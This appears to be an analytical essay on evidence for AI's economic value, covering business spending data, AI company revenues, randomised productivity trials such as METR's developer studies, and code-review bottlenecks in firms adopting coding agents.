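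Experienced buyers can overspend too. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that the taxi and delivery company Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude by the spring. It also relays a warning from Ramp's lead economist that Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, even where a cheaper model would do. But buyers do seem to learn. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes how, by September, some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all their staff. Their spending after such a decision is better evidence of value than their spending before it.

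### Renewal and intensity of use

Adoption rates don't show how many customers try AI and then stop paying. Ramp's rate rose by one percentage point in October, which could mean that one customer in a hundred started paying and none stopped, or that six started and five stopped. The renewal rate, the share of customers who pay again when their term ends, would distinguish these cases. It matters most for contracts of about a year, because someone has to review the results and approve the spending again. A small monthly charge can renew for a long time because nobody has noticed it. Firms may also cancel a chatbot subscription without giving up AI. The Information noted that Google and Microsoft had begun bundling chatbots with their office software, which gives firms a reason to drop ChatGPT or Claude.

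How heavily buyers use a tool shows how much they rely on it, and this varies enormously. Kharazian finds that the median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI. Firms in the top 10% spend $801, and those in the top 1% spend $10,200, or over $120,000 a year, which is as much as many of their employees earn. Firms probably don't spend this much just because AI is fashionable.

But these firms are few and unusual. The top 1% supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses in Ramp's data, and they are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A start-up funded by investors can spend heavily on AI before that spending produces any profit, so part of it reflects investors' hopes. Spending is also concentrated within firms, with engineering teams accounting for 72% of what Ramp can assign to a department. The main newcomer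 is customer support, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

Elsewhere, AI use is common but light. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. Few firms seem to leave agents running unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. If agents were doing most of the work by themselves, weekend token use should be much closer to weekday levels.

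### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually quote an annualized revenue, or run rate, which projects a recent period's revenue over a year. Stewart gave Anthropic's as $65 billion in October 2026. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Customers were therefore paying the two companies at a combined rate of more than $100 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots and coding agents are useless to the people who buy them.

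Run rates can still overstate revenue. Sacra's investment research page *OpenAI* estimates that the company had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That pace would yield about $27 billion a year, yet the company's run rate in July was $40 billion. Fast growth could explain some of the difference, and the way OpenAI calculates the figure may explain some too. Landymore reports that it takes its subscription income and adds a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation.

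The December reports say that OpenAI's growth stalled. Semafor had put the company's run rate at around $25 billion in the spring, and it had roughly doubled by the end of September. It then stayed flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's target. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Rivals have also taken customers, although OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

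Competition between the two leaders doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Among Ramp's customers, spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by only 0.5% in October and spending on OpenAI's by 2.1%. Total AI spending rose 1.65%, or about 22% a year at that rate. That is a sharp slowdown for companies that had been doubling their revenue in months.

Kharazian also found that the average price of a token had fallen 21% in a month. If spending was about level, customers must have bought roughly a quarter more tokens. The value of the work need not have grown as much, because some of those tokens may have been used on trivial jobs or by agents that repeated themselves. But a customer who gets the same work done for less money is better off, even though the seller's revenue falls. Flat revenue is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI's products have become less useful, though it is bad news for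 the company's investors.

### Spending that rests on expectations

Much larger sums than these go into building AI, and people sometimes cite them as proof of its benefits. OpenAI has committed about $600 billion to computing through 2030, The Next Web reports, and expects revenue of more than $280 billion in that year (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). To reach that from $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 54% a year for four years. Some of the data centres are already busy, but the size of the commitment reflects customers that OpenAI hopes to have. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute the investment boom to current and expected demand.

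Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in those data centres, is a step further from the user. It earns revenue when a cloud company or an AI developer buys the chips, even if the customers that buyer expected never come. Adding Nvidia's sales to AI companies' revenue would also count some money twice, because subscriptions help pay for the chips.

Share prices depend on expectations even more directly. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, at a valuation that Landymore gives as $1.5 trillion, or about 23 times its annualized revenue. Investors who pay that much are counting on profits many years away. By 4 December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, although Claude's usefulness had not grown by nearly that much. On the same day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% after the news about OpenAI's revenue,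 even though the capabilities of its machines had not changed.

Some of the money also comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Nvidia was to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, which would run on Nvidia's chips. The suppliers' sales then look like independent demand, even though the suppliers provided part of the money.

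Such a deal is a real exchange. Anthropic gets computing it can use to serve paying customers, and the suppliers' investment covers at most half of what Anthropic agreed to spend. But everyone in the circle is exposed to the same risk because they all depend on the same forecast. If Anthropic's customers spent less than expected, Microsoft and Nvidia could lose sales and their investment could lose value at the same time. What customers outside the circle pay is a safer guide to AI's present value.

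Investors can also overpay for something useful. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value, and many internet companies went bankrupt. The number of Americans online kept growing throughout, and later businesses used cables that failed companies had laid. AI shares could likewise crash even if chatbots and coding agents are worth what people pay for them now. A crash could still hurt users, because investors would stop covering AI companies' losses and some services might become more expensive or disappear. It would then be clearer how many customers think AI is worth its full cost.

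## Experiments on people working with and without AI

People who keep paying for AI can still be wrong about what it does for them. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. Detecting such a mistake requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it, because subscription counts can't reveal it.

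Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can easily mislead, because those who choose to use it differ in other ways too. When the Chinese company Alibaba offered an AI assistant to some of its customer-service agents, those with lower customer ratings used it more. Someone comparing heavy users with light users would have seen worse service from the heavy users and might have blamed the assistant. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who may use AI. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers didn't measure, so any later difference should come from AI or from luck. A confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, shows how much luck could matter.

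### Being offered AI and using it

Noy and Zhang, two MIT economists, ran one of the first of these trials in early 2023 and described it in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and grant writers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Before the second task, they asked half of them to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and allowed them to use it. The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took about 11 minutes (40%) less. Graders who didn't know which group a piece came from rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

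These figures measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Only 80% of the people with the offer used ChatGPT, and somewhere between 10% and 20% of the control group used it anyway. Both facts make the groups more alike and shrink the measured difference. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers divide by the gap in use:

effect of using AI ≈ effect of being offered AI ÷ (share of the offered group who used it − share of the control group who used it)

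Here the gap was 60 to 70 percentage points, so a saving of 11 minutes from being offered ChatGPT implies a saving of roughly 16 to 18 minutes from using it. This estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and it applies only to people who used ChatGPT because of the offer. A firm deciding whether to buy subscriptions needs the 11-minute figure, since some of its staff won't use the tool. The larger figure is more useful to a worker who has already decided to use it.

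The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, fairly generic writing, with no knowledge of a particular company and little need for factual accuracy. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited spent two minutes or less on it. Noy and Zhang expected the gains in ordinary jobs to be somewhat smaller.

Two other early studies took place inside companies. One of them, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The company chose the order of the rollout instead of randomizing it, so the result depends on the assumption that agents who got the assistant early would otherwise have progressed like those who got it later.

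Dell'Acqua and co-authors ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When tasks were within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality, according to the review of early experiments in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Dell'Acqua and co-authors also set a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, and consultants with AI did worse on it than those without. They called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because a task that looks easy can be beyond the model's abilities. Workers who can't tell where the boundary is may trust AI when it is wrong.

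### Faster chats, but just as many repeat contacts

Alibaba's trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. It separately measured how fast agents worked, how customers felt about the service, and whether the customers' problems were solved. Two of the paper's six authors work for Alibaba.

For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. They answered customers of the shopping platform Taobao by text chat, mostly about refunds, exchanges and other problems with orders. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. The agent could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

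| Outcome | Effect of having access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

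Agents with access to the assistant used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, which is why the effects of use are roughly four times as large as the effects of access. Either way, the time savings were small. In an average chat of nearly eight minutes, access saved about five seconds and use saved about 19.

Customers returned with the same problem after 38% of chats, and the assistant did not change that. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer stayed the same. An agent who isn't allowed to approve a refund can use AI to explain this sooner and more politely, but the customer still doesn't get the refund. The assistant improved ratings without reducing repeat contacts, so a manager who looked at only one of these measures would have missed part of the result. Both matter, since customers presumably prefer a quick and pleasant chat even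 when it doesn't solve their problem.

The effects also varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their ratings in the month before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings in the lowest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered them in the highest fifth by 0.28. Among the highest-rated agents, repeat contacts within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points. Taobao agents handle two or three chats at once. When the highest-rated agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats, and they took 9% longer to reply.

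An agent who has had an unusually bad month will tend to have a better one next, with or without AI. Agents in the lowest fifth who got the assistant saw their average rating rise from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is about as large as that whole rise. That would mean similar agents without the assistant hardly improved, which seems unlikely, so the estimated gain at the bottom may be too large. The estimated loss at the top may be too large for the same reason. The direction of both effects is easier to believe, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled saw small declines in quality.

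### Performance after AI is taken away

If weaker workers gain most from AI, they may be learning from it or just handing in its answers. Cruces and colleagues tried to find out which by taking the AI away. Between September and November 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. An attached report contained text, a figure and a table. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong and propose a solution. About half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

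Cruces and colleagues measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On a bell-shaped curve, someone one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84% of people. Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations above those with less. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, so the gap shrank to 0.14. On average, less educated participants with AI did better than more educated participants without it. Unlike the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment, those in this one gained mainly in quality. AI saved them only about 1 to 1.5 minutes on a task that took people without it 10 to 11 minutes.

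An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. This could have biased the grades, since 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their final answer, and one model might give higher grades to another model's prose. Two economics students therefore graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had access to AI, and their grades closely matched the model's. Cruces and colleagues also suspect that 13% of the control group cheated by using AI, because large blocks of text appeared in their answers after they left the page, or because the text looked like a chatbot reply. Such cheating would make the measured effect of access too small.

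After submitting their answers, all participants answered questions about the same problem without AI. Earlier experiments had found that people who relied on AI could do worse once it was gone, but that did not happen here. In the less educated group, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. In the more educated group, the difference was 0.07, which could be due to chance. So AI did no visible harm, but most of its advantage disappeared once participants stopped using it. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the remaining advantage learning, because the questions came minutes later and concerned the same case. Someone who still remembered the café's problem might do no better with a new one.

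How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Among participants who asked it for a lot of help, some finished quickly and others spent longer than usual on the task. Their submitted answers were equally good, so an employer who saw only those couldn't have told the two groups apart, but the slower group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. Participants chose how long to spend rather than being randomly assigned, and careful people may remember more whatever tools they have.

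AI does not always help weaker workers most. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 university students study a technical subject with or without ChatGPT. Students who were good at questioning the chatbot and checking its answers gained far more than the rest, and grades did not predict which students these would be. Cruces and colleagues also cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI business advice. It had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because owners of stronger businesses gained and owners of weaker ones lost. The results in Kenya and Argentina may differ because participants in Argentina could copy a good answer, while the Kenyan business owners had to judge which advice to follow.

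### Programmers who felt faster than they were

In the trial of experienced programmers, participants also had to decide when AI would help, but they knew the work extremely well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial from February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code is public and open to contributions from anyone. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

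Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

It matters that the developers defined each task before the toss. Other experiments count how much code people produce or how many tasks they complete. Cruces and colleagues cite three with 4,867 developers in total, in which an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But a developer with AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or split one job into two, and either can raise the count without any more getting done. METR kept the tasks fixed and measured time instead:

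change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while they thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

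The developers' predictions for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of around 0.6. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, perhaps because people do a task only once, with or without AI, and have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

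Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many continued to use Cursor. This weakens the argument that people who keep using a tool must be getting more done. They may keep it because it makes work easier, which benefits them, but an employer who pays for the tool to speed up development doesn't get that speed.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. One of the 16 developers, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found the result plausible for the kind of task and the models tested, but expected readers to overgeneralize from it. The trial also made this developer less confident in their feeling of being faster now.

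Other people still give high estimates of AI's benefits. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR had measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The two results could both be right, because the survey asked different people and asked about value rather than speed. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew how inaccurate such estimates can be.

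### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It included 10 of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 100-minute task |
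|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, which is easy to misread. The returning developers' result went from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls it "essentially unchanged". The mistake is understandable because METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

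METR doesn't trust the later figures either, mainly because of which developers and tasks ended up in the study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

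Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 90 minutes and the other four to 40, so with AI she would need 700 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 30%. But each task she submits to the trial has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, so she holds back the four that AI helps most. The researchers see only the other six, and they correctly measure a saving of 10% on those. Random assignment can't fix this, because she holds back the four tasks before any are assigned. Now suppose a colleague also has ten 100-minute tasks, and AI would halve the time each one takes, but he refuses to join the trial. The true saving for the two of them is 40%, but the researchers still find 10%.

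These are selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. It is less clear which way other problems skewed the results. Some developers left unfinished some of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

The size of the bias is hard to estimate. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, and 12% faster when developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the true figure could still be higher if the missing tasks were often ones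 that AI could cut from 20 hours to 2. It could also be lower, because developers withheld tasks based on their own predictions, and such predictions had been badly wrong in the first trial.

METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. That seems right. Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than do half of it without AI, which adds some support for a larger speedup. However, the developers in the first trial also liked working with AI, even though it was slowing them down.

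### What the trials can't show

Agents make it difficult even to measure time. All of METR's developers reported their own hours, and in the later trial some started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran. Suppose the agent needs an hour, and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and checking its work. She could report 60 minutes for the task or 10. Reporting 60 greatly understates the benefit, while reporting 10 may leave out time lost in switching between tasks. Neither figure measures how much she got done on the other task, which may be the main gain.

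Quality is even harder to measure. In Noy and Zhang's trial, three professionals graded each piece of writing, but their grades correlated at only 0.44, so they often disagreed about quality. METR's first trial had a stricter check, since the code normally had to satisfy another developer on the project. In METR's second trial, some developers said that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI. Time saved by skipping tests is not the same benefit as time saved by having AI write them.

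Most of these trials were also short. Participants in Argentina spent 21 minutes on the whole experiment, and Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks. Alibaba's agents used the assistant more as the weeks went by, so a longer trial might have found larger effects. But METR's first group showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Tasks set by researchers also tend to favor AI, because short, self-contained problems are easy to describe to a chatbot. Noy and Zhang's participants rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment. Two weeks later, those who used it in their jobs rated it at 3.66.

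The age of the models probably matters more than any of this. Dell'Acqua and co-authors released their results in September 2023, but the paper was not formally published until March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Noy and Zhang used GPT-3.5, and METR measured its slowdown with models that newer ones have long since replaced. These trials are good evidence that AI changed people's output in those settings, but not a reliable guide to how large the change would be today. A newer model might have handled the task that the consultants' AI failed at, but it would still fail at others.

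Up-to-date trials are getting harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't withhold. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, though more of them might then refuse to join. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had AI and was randomly assigned an older or newer model. People with the newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with the older one. This design avoids the refusals, but it measures the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of having AI at all.

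Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the person doing the task. METR counted the time its developers spent answering reviewers' comments, but not the time the reviewers spent reading the code. If AI lets one programmer produce more code, a colleague has more to check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that review has prevented some of the coding gains from agents from reaching firms' output.

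## Why faster tasks may not raise a firm's output

A coding agent speeds up writing code, which is one stage of a longer process. Someone still has to decide what the software should do, review the code, test it and release it to customers. If those stages take as long as before, they become bottlenecks, and the agent can save at most the time that writing the code used to take.

### The bottleneck formula

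Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share f of it k times faster. That share now takes f/k, and the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed of the whole job compared with before:

relative speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes up 30% of a software development job and becomes twice as fast, the whole job takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of its old time, which makes it about 18% faster (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The 30% figure is realistic, since *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of software development. Over that range, doubling the speed gives a gain of 14% to 21%.

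The gain shrinks if the tasks that AI doesn't help with take longer. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that this may happen when a firm hasn't adapted its way of working to AI's output. In the same example, if the other 70% of the job took a tenth longer, the gain would fall from 18% to 9%. If it took about a fifth longer, the gain would disappear.

The formula also assumes that people can spend the time they save on the stages that remain. Suppose six programmers each write two changes a week and four reviewers each check three, so the team finishes 12. If an agent doubles the programmers' speed, they write 24, but the reviewers can still check only 12, so the team still finishes 12. If two programmers then become reviewers, the team can write 16 changes and check 18, so it finishes 16, a third more than before. The formula gives a gain of 43% (f is 0.6 and k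 is 2), which the team could reach only by dividing its time between the two jobs in exactly the right proportion.

Reorganisation can also raise the limit. A firm can let agents do the testing as well as the coding, which increases f, or drop an unnecessary approval step, which removes some of the work that AI couldn't speed up.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) looked for bottlenecks in the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on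 only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are finished versions of a program.

Demirer and colleagues summarise this loss as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With that value, a standard production equation for a single stage becomes:

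relative output = ((1 − f) + f/k³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.5 would turn this equation into the bottleneck formula. muratbuffalo (2026) uses the formula's computer science name, Amdahl's law, in a post also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. An elasticity of zero would describe the team that can't move anyone into review and gains nothing. At 0.25, doubling coding speed in the example job would raise output by 11%, compared with 18% at 0.5, and instant coding would raise it by 13%, compared with 43%.

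Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose sharply after mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google Play. But in all the stores they examined, people did not download or rate new apps more than before in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

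### Coding agents inside firms

Much commercial software never appears on public sites. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, could study its development inside companies because Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave them its data. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, meetings and progress on assigned tasks.

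Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its output rises 15% by October, while the output of a firm that hasn't yet adopted them rises 10%. Economists using this method would attribute the 5-percentage-point difference to the agents.

Older AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, raised the number of lines of code by 12% and the number of submissions (blocks of code sent to colleagues for review) by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and submissions by 23%, and both increases were significant.

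To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted both the tasks that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work, and the whole features or projects, called "epics", that they completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than 12%. Because a simple count would miss a shift to bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

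A gain of up to 12% is consistent with the data and could still be worth having. If coding is 30% of the job, and 30% more code means that coding is 1.3 times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives a gain of about 7%, well within that range. Firms could also have taken some of the benefit by employing fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers.

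### The queue for review

Most of the evidence for a bottleneck comes from code review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written account of the August version, average review time rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of submissions to which reviewers asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13%. Submissions did not get significantly longer, so their length can't explain the extra time. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project, and looked at the junior's work about once a week.

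Worse drafts could explain the extra requests, but so could stricter rules. The same engineer's company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Such a rule is still a drawback of using agents, but a firm could relax it if the agents became more reliable, even if people reviewed no faster.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, and the result for finished work changed. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives the new figures, which include five more months of data.

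| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Period covered | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Code submissions | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | Not significant; gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Comments per submission | +35% | +38.6% |

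The new estimate for finished work is higher than the August version's upper limit. The difference may be due to better agents, firms learning to use them, or the change in the sample. Anyone who still cites the paper as showing that agents don't raise output is relying on the older version. But the bottleneck remains, since resolved tasks rose by less than two-fifths as much as submissions in percentage terms. The time from submission to approval also increased, by 56.1%.

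Firms have tried to move people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. But they also found that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, which makes reviewers harder to replace than those in the invented team. AI has taken over little of the review work, even though 79.1% of firms have adopted AI review tools.

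Firms could clear the queue by reviewing less carefully, but they might then release more bugs, which counts of finished tasks don't show. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and Woodruff argues that this is because reviewers caught the problems before release. In the paper's simulations, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that these results will encourage managers to approve code that nobody understands.

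Some firms may already rely on AI agents to review code that the agents themselves wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations did this and 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an obvious interest in the bottleneck finding.

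### Did firms' prospects affect when they adopted agents?

Chen and Stratton's estimates depend on the assumption that, without AI, early adopters would have followed the same path as later ones. They point out that firms have to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run small pilots before buying software. The time this takes varies a lot, and they think it plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

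That assumption is easier to accept for two firms that adopted agents a few months apart than for an early adopter and a firm that never adopted them. The method compares changes, so the estimate isn't biased if early adopters were always more productive. It is biased if their prospects were changing anyway. A firm might buy agents because it is about to expand, which would make the estimated benefit too large. The estimate would be too small if the firm bought them because its engineers were falling behind.

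Simply comparing high and low adopters of AI would be a worse way to measure its effect. Jellyfish reports that, over three months, the companies that used AI most had twice as many code submissions as low adopters. Chen and Stratton, also using Jellyfish data, found an increase of only 23%. The two figures compare different groups of firms, but busy, fast-growing companies probably also adopt more AI, and in a simple comparison all of their extra work would look like an effect of AI.

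The gap between code and finished work is more reliable than either estimate alone. A firm that was about to expand would probably have written more code and finished more tasks anyway, which would inflate both estimates. This growth could explain the gap only if it affected one much more than the other, as it might early in a big project, when engineers write a lot of code and finish little.

An industry-wide change could also be mistaken for an effect of agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers on public projects and found that reviews became faster and more permissive after agents arrived. The same thing happened on projects without agents, so the agents were probably not responsible. Chen and Stratton also have a comparison group, which guards against this mistake but not against other changes a firm makes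 while adopting agents, such as a new approval rule. The firms they studied also all pay to track their engineers' work, so they may be better organised than most.

### What executives report

Software firms use AI unusually heavily, and executives elsewhere report much smaller effects. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, though their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

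They forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people rather than producing more. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

One survey, however, appears to show gains for whole firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports what 734 US finance executives said near the end of 2025 about how AI had changed their firms' revenue, employment and other results that year. Their answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025, and they expected a gain of roughly 1.8% in 2026.

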